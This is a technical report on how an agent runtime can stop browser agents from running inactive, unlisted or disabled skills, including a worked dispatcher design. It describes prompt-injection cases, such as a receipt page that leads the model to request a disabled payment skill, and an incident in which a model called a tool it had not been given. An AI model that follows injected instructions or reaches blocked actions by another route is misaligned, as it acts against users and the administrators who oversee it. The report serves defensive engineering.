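# Preventing browser agents from running inactive, unlisted or disabled skills

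## Browser agents, skills and the runtime that executes them

A browser agent is a language model that reads and operates web pages through software, usually to carry out a task that someone has described in ordinary words, such as downloading last month's invoices from a supplier's site. Users and developers can extend many of these agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions that may also contain scripts. Over time, an agent accumulates skills that the current task doesn't need, that an administrator has disabled, or that nobody approved. The runtime is the ordinary program that surrounds the model, lists the actions the model can request and carries out those requests. It must prevent code in unneeded, disabled or unapproved skills from running, even when a web page has tricked the model or the model's output is malformed.

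### From request to action

The runtime can do the job because the model can act only through it. A language model produces only text. To affect anything outside the conversation, it must write a structured request that names a tool (a function the runtime has offered to execute) and supplies the tool's arguments. *How tool use works*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives each tool's description and, later, its output, but never its code.

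Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The runtime sends that request to the model along with descriptions of the available browser tools, 27 by default. The model returns two requests, one for `navigate` with a web address and one for `read_page` limited to interactive elements. Nothing happens in the browser until the runtime's dispatcher, which turns a requested tool name into an execution, loads the address, reads the page and returns both results as text. The second result is a short list of links and buttons, each with a tag, so the model can next request a click on `ref_2`, the "Getting started" link. The dispatcher clicks the link and returns the new page as text, and the cycle repeats until the model answers the user in prose instead of requesting another tool.

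(A few tools, web search among them, run on the model provider's own servers. The division of labour is the same there, with the provider's software in the runtime's place.)

Two points in the same documentation are important for disabled skills. A developer can switch off individual browser tools, which removes their descriptions from what the model receives. Anthropic warns that the model may still request such a tool and tells developers to return an error if it does. The developer's code must also enforce input limits. For example, the description of the `wait` tool gives a maximum of 30 seconds, but the service that relays the model's output does not enforce it. Whether a tool is advertised (shown to the model as available) is therefore separate from whether it can be executed. Removing a tool from the list makes a request for it less likely, but only the dispatcher can make the request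 fail.

### What is in a skill

A skill is a package of know-how about when and how to use tools, which are single functions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic devised the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. In *Agent Skills* (2025), the programmer Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", and noted that Cursor, GitHub and VS Code had already adopted it.

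The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only that a skill be a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. That file opens with a manifest, a block of labelled YAML fields, followed by instructions in Markdown. The manifest must include a name and a description. The name may have up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens and must match the folder's name. The description, of up to 1,024 characters, covers what the skill does and when to use it. The four optional fields are a licence, a compatibility note, free-form metadata and `allowed-tools`, an experimental list that pre-approves tools but does not restrict the skill to them. The folder may also contain subfolders named `scripts` for executable code, `references` for further documentation and `assets` for templates and data.

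None of the standard's six fields can disable a skill. The standard covers the contents of a skill's folder, so each runtime has to define when a skill must not run.

Runtimes load a skill in stages to save space in the model's limited working text (its context). At startup, the runtime scans the skill folders and gives the model each skill's name and description, which take up roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or word fragment). The full instructions enter the context only when the model or the user activates the skill, and the specification recommends keeping them under 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference files come last, one by one, if the task calls for them.

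Anthropic's worked example is a skill for handling PDF documents. The model sees from the description that the skill fits the task, reads SKILL.md, and follows a pointer there to a second file about filling in forms. The folder also holds a Python script that lists every field in a PDF form, and the model can have the script run without loading either the script or the PDF into its context. This is efficient, but it also means that the model can trigger a program it has never read, so it cannot apply any caution it has learned about dangerous code.

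Runtimes differ in how they start the script. In the PDF example, the model reads the skill through a general command-line tool, which can start any script in any folder it can access, including one that belongs to a skill the runtime never activated. Microsoft's implementation has a dedicated tool, `run_skill_script`, backed by a script runner that the developer supplies. A single runner gives the developer one obvious place to put a check, but the model can bypass that check if it also has a command line.

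### Pages from strangers, logins from the user

A browser agent needs more care than other agents that run code, because it reads text that anyone may have written while it has access to the user's accounts.

What a browser agent can access depends on where it runs. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements in *Mind the Web*. An agent built as a browser extension runs in the user's own browser and has access to its open tabs, active sessions and sometimes local files. An agent that launches a fresh browser on the user's machine starts logged out but can still reach the disk. A remote agent in an isolated environment starts with no logged-in sessions and no access to the user's disk, although some remote services let the user log in and then preserve the session. Commercial products offer the same choice. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes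 a separate browser that leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user includes them, whereas the company's Chrome extension acts on the page the user already has open, with the accounts already signed in.

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or tool result that the model follows as if its user had written it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest of the mailbox to an attacker.

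Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Web programmers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have a similar fix, because they have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He concludes that designers should focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

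Models have become much harder to fool since he wrote that in December 2025. Anthropic's current test uses attacks from professional red-teamers (people paid to break the system). Without added safeguards, the attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the later Opus 5. When additional software scanned page content and reviewed each action, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. These are good results, but they are relevant to how often a manipulated request will reach the dispatcher, not to what the dispatcher should do when one arrives. Anthropic itself also calls prompt injection a moving target.

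The reach of a successful injection depends largely on ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Similarly, a program running under a user's account can open the user's files without presenting anything, merely because of where it runs. The paper also describes the confused deputy, a program manipulated into using its authority for the wrong purpose. A browser agent under injection is a clear example.

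Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill grants no new privilege but lets the skill direct an agent that already has the user's files, network access and credentials. They examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found evidence that half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could reach credentials. Most of those skills are not malicious. In the crawls they cite, one marketplace grew from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later.

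### Bad requests, hostile and accidental

Some requests that should not run come from an adversary, who may inject instructions into a page or work through the skill itself. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a malicious skill can contain harmful code in its scripts or harmful directions in the text that the agent reads and follows. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from public repositories of the skill marketplace ClawHub and concludes that most are familiar supply-chain abuse repackaged as skills and come from a few large campaigns.

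Other requests are malformed without any adversary being involved. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, reports that in ordinary runs models sometimes call a tool by the wrong name because they have invented a name or forgotten the right one. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) counted mistakes of this general kind in 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent. In 43.9% of the runs, the agent made at least one call that its environment could not satisfy. Most of those calls pointed at files or Python modules that did not exist, while 12.7% broke the tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments it accepts. Schema errors made up roughly one in a hundred of all calls in the set. The rate may differ for browser agents, but a dispatcher that handles thousands of calls will probably receive some malformed ones.

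*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) gives a finer breakdown of tool-call errors. A model may name a tool that does not exist, add or omit an argument, give a value of the wrong type ("lots" where the tool needs an amount), or fill in one tool's arguments in the shape of another's. It may also make a well-formed call to a real tool that it was not offered at that step, which is the usual form of a call to an inactive or disabled skill. Iyer collected 322 such errors from ten models, using prompts written to provoke them, so the total gives no base rate. Invented tools appeared 3 times when the provider's interface held the model to the supplied schemas, compared with 34 times when the model wrote its request as free text for the runtime to parse.

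In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 248 skills (about 4%) had a manifest that would not parse. According to the Agent Skills implementers' guide, the usual cause is a value that contains a colon but isn't in quotation marks.

It can be hard to tell whether a skill's unwanted behavior is malicious or accidental, even after reading the whole skill. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 skills took actions beyond what the user's task required. One of them, a focus-session tracker, also instructed the agent to collect command histories and network settings and send them out. Either an attacker or a careless developer who wanted diagnostics might write that instruction. Wu and colleagues include both cases because the resulting actions are the same.

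The dispatcher receives only a name and some arguments. If the name belongs to a disabled skill, the request may have come from a sentence planted on a web page, from a message sent before the administrator disabled the skill, or from confusion between two similar names. The request can be identical in all these cases, so a runtime that tried to establish the cause first would have to guess at the model's reasons. Guessing is useful for actions such as sending an email, which can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. It therefore makes sense for the Chrome extension's classifier to compare each proposed action with what the user asked for. Whether an administrator has disabled a skill does not depend on the conversation, so the runtime can look up the skill's status and refuse the request.

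### An expenses agent with four skills

The rest of this report uses the example of an employee who prepares expense claims with a browser agent. The agent works in the employee's own browser, which is signed in to the company's expenses system, a supplier portal and webmail. The agent's skills folder contains four skills.

| Skill | Purpose | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read-page` | Picks out dates, amounts and sellers from a receipt page | Active: loaded for the current task |
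| `export-table` | Turns a table on a page into a spreadsheet file, using a script | Inactive: allowed, but not loaded for this task |
| `pay-invoice` | Pays a supplier through the portal | Disabled by the administrator |
| `coupon-finder` | Searches for discount codes, using a script | Unlisted: in the folder, but on nobody's list of permitted skills |

`coupon-finder` could be there without anyone having done anything unusual. Many agents scan a shared folder, `.agents/skills/`, so a skill installed for one program automatically becomes visible to the others. The Agent Skills guide recommends this.

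The employee asks the agent to total this month's receipts. A stranger has added a line to one receipt page telling the reader to settle an outstanding invoice, and the model requests `pay-invoice`. On another day, with no stranger involved, the model confuses two names and requests the script in `coupon-finder` when the job needed `export-table`. The operating system won't stop either request, because all four folders are on the same disk under the same user account, and a process running under that account can start either script. The differences in the table's last column exist only in the runtime's own records and settings.

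## What it means for a skill to be inactive, unlisted or disabled

The runtime can refuse `pay-invoice` only if its records give the skill a definite status. Product settings often leave that status unclear, because turning a skill "off" might remove its name from the model's list, make the runtime refuse requests for it, or delete its files from the machine. Any of these can happen without the other two.

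### Visible, invocable and reachable

A skill is visible when its name or description is in the model's context. It is invocable when the runtime will load its instructions or start its scripts on request. Its code is reachable when the agent can access it by any means, including tools unrelated to skills, such as a command line that can open the folder.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a skill is visible, whether it can be invoked and whether its files remain on disk can vary separately. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a user can hide a skill from the model and still run it by typing its name. Another setting lets the model invoke a skill that the user can't. When an organisation turns skills off for its accounts, Claude Code stops loading the skills it had downloaded and moves them to a trash folder, where they stay for 30 days by default. During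 that time the skills can't be seen or invoked, but any program with access to the folder can still open their scripts.

In the agent framework Haystack, by contrast, the skill tools read instructions and files but never execute anything, so deepset, the company behind it, tells developers to supply a separate tool if they want scripts to run. A Haystack skill can therefore be visible and loaded while the agent has no way to run its script.

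"Inactive", "unlisted" and "disabled" refer only to invoking a skill. Blocking other ways to access its files depends on the shell's permissions and the sandbox.

### What may run now

Five sets are enough to state the rule:

- R, the registered skills, whose manifests the runtime has read and recorded
- L, the skills on the allowlist
- A, the active skills, which the requesting agent has loaded for its current task
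- D, the skills that a user or administrator has disabled
- N, the skills that a rule denies in the present circumstances

The skills whose scripts and tools may run are then:

`runnable = (R ∩ L ∩ A) \ (D ∪ N)`

To run, a skill must belong to all of the first three sets and to neither of the last two. The runtime must check this each time skill code is about to start, because any of the sets can change during a session.

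A disabled skill stays off until someone turns it back on, whereas a denial can start or end as the situation changes. Google Cloud gives an example for agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). An administrator writes a rule in ordinary English against loading any skill that can send messages if the conversation contains text from web pages, inbound email or uploaded documents. The `send_email` skill is available when the session starts, but the rule denies it once the agent has read a web page.

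In the expenses example, the runtime registers everything it finds in the skills folder. Suppose the administrator approved `pay-invoice` last year and has since disabled it, but it is still on the allowlist and no denial rule applies.

| Skill | In R | In L | In A | In D | In N | May run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read-page` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| `export-table` | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
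| `pay-invoice` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| `coupon-finder` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

R ∩ L ∩ A contains only `read-page`. D ∪ N contains only `pay-invoice`, so subtracting it changes nothing and the answer is {`read-page`}.

Subtracting D matters even though `pay-invoice` isn't active, because the model can usually activate a skill by requesting it, and an instruction on a receipt page may lead it to request this one. If the runtime wrongly grants the request, A becomes {`read-page`, `pay-invoice`}, the intersection contains both skills, and only the subtraction of D keeps the payment script from running. If the model loads `export-table` instead, the result is {`read-page`, `export-table`}, as the administrator intended.

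An inactive skill is in (R ∩ L) \ (A ∪ D ∪ N), so one load request is enough to run it. An unlisted skill is any installed skill outside L, whether or not the runtime has registered it. A disabled skill is any member of D. A skill can be both unlisted and disabled, but a disabled skill never counts as inactive.

Not every product has an allowlist (L). Claude Code's per-skill setting treats a skill with no entry as on, so `coupon-finder` would be inactive there rather than unlisted, and the model could load it. Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents, offers an allowlist. In Microsoft's reference example, the developer passes a set of approved names to a method called `UseFilter`, which drops every other skill in the folder. Microsoft (2026) has since added skill sources for Python developers that can filter similarly.

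### Who may change a skill's status

The five sets protect against a manipulated model only if the model can't edit most of them. The model must be able to load and unload permitted skills to choose the right one for a task, but it has no comparable need to approve or re-enable skills.

| Change | Who may cause it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install | User or administrator | Joins R |
| Approve | Administrator, or the user on a personal machine | Joins L |
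| Load for a task | Model or user | Joins A, if permitted |
| Unload | Model, user, or the runtime when the task ends | Leaves A |
| Withdraw approval | Whoever may approve | Leaves L and A |
| Disable | User or administrator | Joins D, leaves A |
| Re-enable | Whoever disabled it, or someone with more authority | Leaves D, returns as inactive |

A skill that someone re-enables should come back as inactive. The task for which the agent loaded it may be over, and the administrator who re-enables it is approving future use, not resuming that task. The source code of AgentSociety2, a framework for simulating societies of agents, works this way. It keeps one set of visible skills and another of activated skills. Removing a skill from the visible set also deactivates it, but restoring it to that set does not reactivate it.

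In some runtimes, the model's ordinary actions can change R as well as A. Claude Code loads skills from a subfolder of the project when the model first reads or edits a file there, rather than at startup, and they stay available for the rest of the session. The model can therefore add to R without requesting a skill. This is convenient in a large code repository, but a browser agent that downloads files from strangers would also need a fixed allowlist of skills.

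The agent Koda lets the model remove its own tool restrictions, as the source file *skill_scope.rs* shows. When the model activates a skill that lists its allowed tools, Koda hides all other tools from the model, except a few that are always available, and has a check that refuses calls to the hidden ones. But `ActivateSkill` is always available, and activating a skill without a tool list clears the restriction. This is reasonable if the purpose is to keep the model focused. A restriction meant to hold against a manipulated model needs a limit, set by the user or administrator, that activating a skill can't loosen.

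The settings that turn skills off also need protection. Claude Code's `/skills` menu saves the user's choices to a settings file in the project folder, and an agent that could write to such a file could re-enable skills the user had disabled. Anthropic's managed settings, which an organisation deploys and users cannot override, are a better place for an administrator's decisions.

### The switches in Claude Code

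Claude Code's documented controls cover most of the distinctions above, though Claude Code is not mainly a browser agent. Some of these controls are values of the `skillOverrides` setting, which is stored outside the skill's folder. Others are fields in the skill's manifest that Anthropic added to the six in the open standard.

| Control | What the model sees | Model may invoke | User may invoke |
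| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `skillOverrides`: `on` (the default) | Name and description | Yes | Yes |
| `skillOverrides`: `name-only` | Name | Yes | Yes |
| `skillOverrides`: `user-invocable-only` | Nothing | Not on its own | Yes |
| `skillOverrides`: `off` | Nothing | No | No |
| Manifest: `disable-model-invocation: true` | Nothing | Not on its own | Yes |
| Manifest: `user-invocable: false` | Name and description | Yes | No |

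The value `off` comes closest to "disabled" as defined here. It hides the skill from the model and from the user's menus, and it also blocks the skill from running, so a request that gives the skill's full name returns an error.

The main gap in `skillOverrides` is that it doesn't apply to skills from plugins, which are installable bundles that can contain skills, tools and other extensions. If the `pay-invoice` skill had come from a plugin, an administrator who set it to `off` in the settings file would not have disabled it. Anthropic directs users to the separate `/plugin` menu, where they can disable the whole plugin.

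The `disable-model-invocation` field in a skill's manifest is for skills such as `deploy`, which a person wants to run when they choose. If the model tries to invoke one anyway, Claude Code blocks the call. The user can still run the skill by starting a message with its name, or write something like "go ahead and /deploy to staging", which permits the model to run it while answering that message. In the second case, the model judges from the wording whether the user really asked. A browser agent with a similar feature would have to accept the permission only from text the user typed, because a web page can contain the same words. Anyone who can edit the skill can also remove the field from its manifest.

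When Claude Code blocks such a call, it also instructs the model not to reproduce the skill's steps some other way. That instruction is necessary because a skill is partly know-how, and the model still has its ordinary tools and may know how to deploy software without the skill. Similarly, with `pay-invoice` disabled, the expenses agent can still open the supplier portal, where the employee is signed in, and click the payment button. Disabling a skill only stops its code from running, so an administrator who wants to prevent payments has to restrict the portal too.

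Claude Code's deny rules correspond to N. A rule that names only the `Skill` tool stops the model from invoking any skill, while `Skill(deploy *)` stops it from invoking `deploy`, whatever the arguments. Anthropic describes these rules as limits on the model, so an administrator who also wants to stop users should set the skill to `off`.

### How long an activation lasts

In Claude Code, invoking a skill has several effects that last for different lengths of time, so "active" does not describe a single condition with one start and one end.

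When a skill is invoked, its instructions enter the conversation and stay there. If the conversation grows too long and Claude Code summarises it, the runtime re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each recently invoked skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total, so older skills may drop out. But the `allowed-tools` grant, which lets the model use certain tools without asking the user, ends when the user sends the next message.

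Suppose `export-table` pre-approves its own script. The employee asks for a spreadsheet of February's receipts, the model invokes the skill, and the script runs without a permission prompt. The employee then writes "now do March". The model still has the skill's instructions and will probably try to run the script again, but the pre-approval has lapsed, so the normal permission rules apply. Claude Code asks the employee first unless another rule allows the script.

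This expiry is a sensible default, since old text in the context shouldn't carry old permissions with it. However, invoking the skill again renews the grant for that turn, so the expiry doesn't protect the employee from a manipulated model that is free to invoke the skill itself.

A manifest can also list tools to remove in its `disallowed-tools` field. This restriction also ends when the user sends their next message, even though the skill's instructions are still influencing the model. A skill's author therefore can't rely on this field to ban a dangerous tool for as long as the skill has influence.

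A hook is a command that the runtime runs automatically when some event occurs, such as a file edit. A skill can declare hooks in its manifest. Hooks last longest, because Claude Code registers them when the skill is invoked and keeps running them until the session ends. The model doesn't request each run, so the runtime has to test the set expression for hooks as well as for the model's tool calls.

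### Loading and running in three other products

Microsoft, Google and IBM each publish agent software that loads skills in stages. The model normally loads a skill's instructions and then runs its script. The documentation is much less clear about what happens if the model tries to run the script without loading the instructions first.

| Product | Tools for loading and running | Approval by default | Must the skill be loaded before its script runs? |
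| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | `load_skill`, `read_skill_resource`, `run_skill_script` | Required for all three in the newer Python interface; optional on the reference page | No check documented |
| Google ADK | `list_skills`, `load_skill`, `load_skill_resource`, `run_skill_script` | None documented for these four | The model receives an instruction to load first; no check documented |
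| IBM watsonx Orchestrate | No tool names given in IBM's worked example | None documented | The example loads first; no check documented |

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether approval is required by default. According to Microsoft's *What's New in Agent Skills* (2026), all three tools require the host application's approval by default, so the agent pauses until the application approves or rejects the request. The reference page, written for an older interface, still describes script approval as an option that the developer turns on. Developers need to check which behaviour their installed version has. They should also check Microsoft's sample code, which prints each request and then approves it automatically, so copying it unchanged leaves out any human decision. Even a careful human approver may not know that an administrator has disabled a skill, so approval can't replace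 a lookup in D.

Microsoft's framework shows `run_skill_script` to the model as soon as any available skill has a script, even if the model hasn't loaded that skill. This suggests that the model can run a script without first loading its skill, but doesn't prove it, because the dispatcher could still refuse the call.

The default instructions in Google's *Skills for ADK agents* require the model to read a skill's instructions with `load_skill` before using the skill. This rule is only text in the model's context, so a confused or manipulated model may not follow it. ADK is stricter about running scripts. According to Google's *Package-level declarations*, the Kotlin version offers `run_skill_script` only if the developer has configured an environment for it. The tool then copies the skill into that environment and runs a command that the model supplies. The TypeScript version has a tool for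 scripts that the model writes itself, which is off by default and requires a person to confirm each use.

ADK also handles a skill's tools differently from its scripts. Extra tools listed in a skill's manifest load only while the skill is active, according to Google's *Grounding RMI ADK agents in domain expertise with skills*, so Google Cloud can promise that refusing `load_skill` for `send_email` keeps the skill's outbound tools away from the agent for the session. The documentation describes no comparable guarantee for scripts. Google Cloud's policies can also intercept `run_skill_script`, so an administrator should write a second rule for it instead of relying on the refusal to load.

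IBM describes the firmest limit on tools. In its example, an agent has one skill for checking inventory and another for placing orders. When the user asks whether a product is running low, the runtime loads the inventory skill and limits the agent to its own tools and those listed in the skill's `allowed-tools` field. The agent then can't see or call the ordering tools. In Claude Code and the open standard, the same field only pre-approves tools, so an administrator who moves a skill from IBM's product to Claude Code would lose the restriction even if the manifest is unchanged.

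It is therefore unclear from the public documentation whether any of these three products refuses to run the script of a skill that the agent hasn't loaded. AgentSociety2's code allows an inactive skill's script to run. Before running a script, the runtime checks that the skill is registered and visible and that the script file exists inside the skill's folder, but it doesn't check the set of activated skills it maintains. Adding that check would take about two lines.

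Checking that a skill is loaded before running its scripts would stop a model that confuses two names from accidentally running a script whose instructions it hasn't loaded. Loading would also become a separate, recorded step that a policy or a person could block. The check wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who could get the model to load the skill first. Developers who use Microsoft's framework can add the check to the script runner they supply.

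### Four hard cases

If an administrator disables `export-table` while the agent is using it, the skill joins D and the next request to run its script fails. The set expression doesn't cover a script that is already running, so the runtime needs a separate policy for that case. Ending the process is safer unless a half-finished job would do more harm. The runtime should also unregister the skill's hooks. The skill's instructions may stay in the context and lead the model to request the script again, which is harmless as long as the runtime keeps refusing.

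A change to a skill's status may take time to reach the runtime. Claude Code detects within the session when someone deletes a personal skill's folder, but instructions it has already loaded remain. It checks for changes to skills downloaded from the user's online account about every 10 minutes while someone is working and every 40 minutes when the session is idle. If an administrator turns off such a skill in an emergency, it will probably keep working for several minutes. Microsoft's framework caches its skill tools and instructions after first building them, and Microsoft recommends leaving the cache on in production. Developers who rely on `UseFilter` to withdraw a skill should therefore test whether the change takes effect without a restart.

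A subagent is an agent that another agent gives part of a job. R, L and D describe the installation and should apply to both agents. Because A describes what one agent loaded for one task, the subagent should start with an empty A or with skills that someone explicitly chose for it. Claude Code lets users preload skills into a subagent, which puts their full instructions in its context from the start, but it does not allow this for skills marked `disable-model-invocation`. The agent framework from trpc-group records each loaded skill under the name of the agent that loaded it, which keeps each agent's activations separate. In Koda, each run of the main loop starts with no tool restriction, and the tool for calling other agents is always available, so a subagent with its own loop would start without its parent's restriction unless other code passes it on.

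If an employee schedules a task to run `export-table` on the first of each month and an administrator disables the skill on the 20th, the runtime should check the skill's status when the task fires and report the failure instead of looking for a similar skill. It's also unclear who is invoking the skill, since the employee wrote its name weeks ago and isn't present when the task fires. Claude Code handles this cautiously for tasks scheduled within a session. A skill marked `disable-model-invocation` won't run when such a task fires, even though the same user could run it by typing its name. Whether a skill is available also depends on where the task runs. A scheduled task in the desktop app loads the skills in the user's personal folder, but one in the cloud starts a fresh session that can't read that folder and reports that the skill was not found.

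Suppose an employee reopens last week's conversation after the settings have changed, and a line in it records that the agent loaded `export-table`. The runtime shouldn't treat that line as evidence that the skill is active now. By default, trpc-group's framework clears its record of loaded skills before each new run. The old line stays in the conversation, but the framework doesn't use it to restore the skill's instructions. If a developer chooses the mode that keeps skills loaded for the whole session, the runtime has to compare the saved set with the current settings. AgentSociety2 has the right operation for this. Whenever it receives a new set of visible skills, it deactivates any skill that is no longer visible.

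An agent may be unable to check the current settings. Claude Code keeps downloaded skills on disk and loads them in later sessions even when it can't contact the user's account. This lets people work offline, but a laptop that was offline when the administrator turned off a skill can keep loading it until the next successful check.

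## Checking every tool call before it runs

The dispatcher must check every call when it arrives, because a tool missing from the model's list can still run. In many runtimes, the code that builds the list is separate from the code that runs the tools. For example, Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, has an experimental function, *filterActiveTools()*, that can limit the tools sent to the model in a particular step to those a developer names. A developer who used it to hide `pay-invoice` from the model would still need a separate check to refuse calls to that tool.

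### The reference monitor

The principle dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, some data or a device against a list of what the program or its user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. For skills, the agent has a row, each skill has a column, and a cell contains "execute" if the agent may run that skill.

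Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argued that if a system exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small. The Honeywell HIS 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system, didn't meet this requirement. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system itself couldn't serve as the monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to analyse completely.

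An agent runtime can fail in the same way. Its dispatcher may be short and correct, but the runtime may also start skill code from hooks, scheduled tasks or a button that resumes a paused job. Any of these that bypasses the dispatcher needs its own status check, which someone has to keep up to date. It's simpler to send them all through the dispatcher.

The exemption for a general command-line tool is harder to remove, because one permitted call to the tool can start a disabled skill's script. A browser agent's developer can either leave out the command line or run it in a sandbox that has no access to the folders of disabled skills.

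Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the requirement to check every access its usual name, complete mediation. The paper drew two consequences that matter for agents. The system needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since.

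Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that missing checks can go unnoticed for a long time because people rarely try a forbidden path during ordinary work. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted protection mechanisms to be simple enough to inspect line by line.

### A dispatcher, step by step

The pseudocode below applies these ideas to skills. As defined earlier, `runnable(agent)` is the set of skills that are registered, allowed and active, minus any that are disabled or denied.

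```
dispatch(message, source, agent):
    call = parse(message)
    if call is malformed:
        return refuse("malformed request")

    tool = registry.find(call.name)        # exact match, no second lookup
    if tool is missing:
        return refuse("no such tool")

    skill = owner(tool, call)
    if skill not in runnable(agent):
        return refuse("skill not available")

    if call.arguments do not fit tool.schema:
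        return refuse("invalid arguments")

    if source may not make this call:
        return refuse("source not permitted")

    if tool needs approval:
        if user does not approve this exact call:
            return refuse("not approved")
        if skill not in runnable(agent):   # status may have changed
            return refuse("skill not available")

    result = tool.run(call.arguments)
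    log(call, source, result)
    return result
```

`refuse` logs the attempt and returns an error without running anything. `parse` must produce one tool name and one set of arguments, or fail.

The registry is a table that the runtime builds from the manifests it has read. Each entry holds a tool's name, the function or script to run, the skill that owns the tool and the schema for its arguments. If a name isn't in the table, the runtime doesn't look for it anywhere else. Built-in browser tools such as `navigate` don't come from a skill, so the runtime can give them an owner that is always active.

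Finding the owner is easy if every script has its own registered name. It is harder in Microsoft's and Google's frameworks, which both run scripts through one general tool called `run_skill_script`. The tool is permitted, but the skill whose script the model has requested may not be, so `owner` has to read the skill's name from the arguments and look up that exact name. If the dispatcher checked only the tool's name, it couldn't distinguish a request for the script in `pay-invoice` from a request for the one in `export-table`.

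The status check comes before the argument check so that the model is less likely to retry a skill it can't use. If the model calls a disabled payment skill and gets back "amount must be a number", it will probably correct the amount and try again. The error "Skill not available" gives it no reason to retry.

The runtime has to determine the source of a request from the channel it arrived through. The source might be the model, a user who typed a skill's name, a hook or a scheduled task. The dispatcher can't rely on a source given in the message, because whoever wrote the message could have put anything there.

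Approval comes late so that people see only calls that could run, with the arguments that the tool will receive. Their approval covers only that call. The dispatcher then checks the skill's status again, because an administrator might disable the skill while an employee leaves the approval prompt open over lunch. Relying on the earlier check would mean trusting a remembered result, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and looking up the status again takes almost no work.

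The order of the earlier checks affects the error message more than it affects safety, since a call has to pass all of them. A developer could sensibly check the source first. But asking for approval before validating the arguments would be a mistake, because the user might approve something different from what runs.

For each tool call, including those it refuses, the runtime should log the tool, the owning skill, the source and the outcome. If it refuses several requests for `pay-invoice` after the agent has read the same receipt page, that page is worth inspecting. For actions such as payments, the runtime should also write an entry before execution, so that a crash halfway through still leaves a record that the action had started.

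### The four skills at the dispatcher

Suppose each skill in the expenses example has one tool or script, which the runtime registers under the skill's name, and that `export-table` needs approval because it writes a file.

| Request from the model | Result | Deciding check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read-page` | Runs | Passes all of them |
| `export-table`, before loading | Refused | Skill status: inactive |
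| `export-table`, after loading | Runs if the employee approves | Approval |
| `pay-invoice` | Refused | Skill status: disabled |
| `coupon-finder` | Refused | Skill status: unlisted |
| `export-tables` | Refused | Registry: no such name |

The dispatcher rejects `pay-invoice` before the approval step, so the employee never sees a prompt to pay an invoice. If the prompt did appear, a busy employee who was already approving a series of harmless steps might well click "yes".

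When the model confuses `coupon-finder` with `export-table`, it gets an error and can load the right skill. The misspelled `export-tables` also fails, even though the intended name is obvious. If the dispatcher ran the closest match instead, a different mistake might trigger an unintended payment.

If the stranger writes a sentence on the receipt page asking the agent to load `export-table` and run it with valid arguments, the request passes every automatic check, because the administrator has allowed that skill. The only remaining safeguards are the approval prompt and then any limits the runtime has placed on the script itself.

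### Lookups that reach too far

*The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes what happens when a runtime lacks a closed registry. Czapla was working in SolveIt, a programming environment from the research company Answer.AI, when Claude 4.5 called `add_msg`, a tool he hadn't given it. The model made up the arguments, the call worked, and a new note appeared in the conversation.

The cause was a mismatch between the tools shown to the model and the functions it could call. The library that handled the calls took descriptions of the permitted tools, which it showed to the model. It could also take a namespace, a collection of named functions in which it looked up each call. If the developer supplied only the tools, the library built the namespace from them and couldn't find any other function. But tools are often defined elsewhere, such as in the user's running Python session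 or on a remote server. A developer may then find it convenient to describe a few of the tools to the model and pass the entire session as the namespace. Unless the library makes another check, this lets the model call any function in the session.

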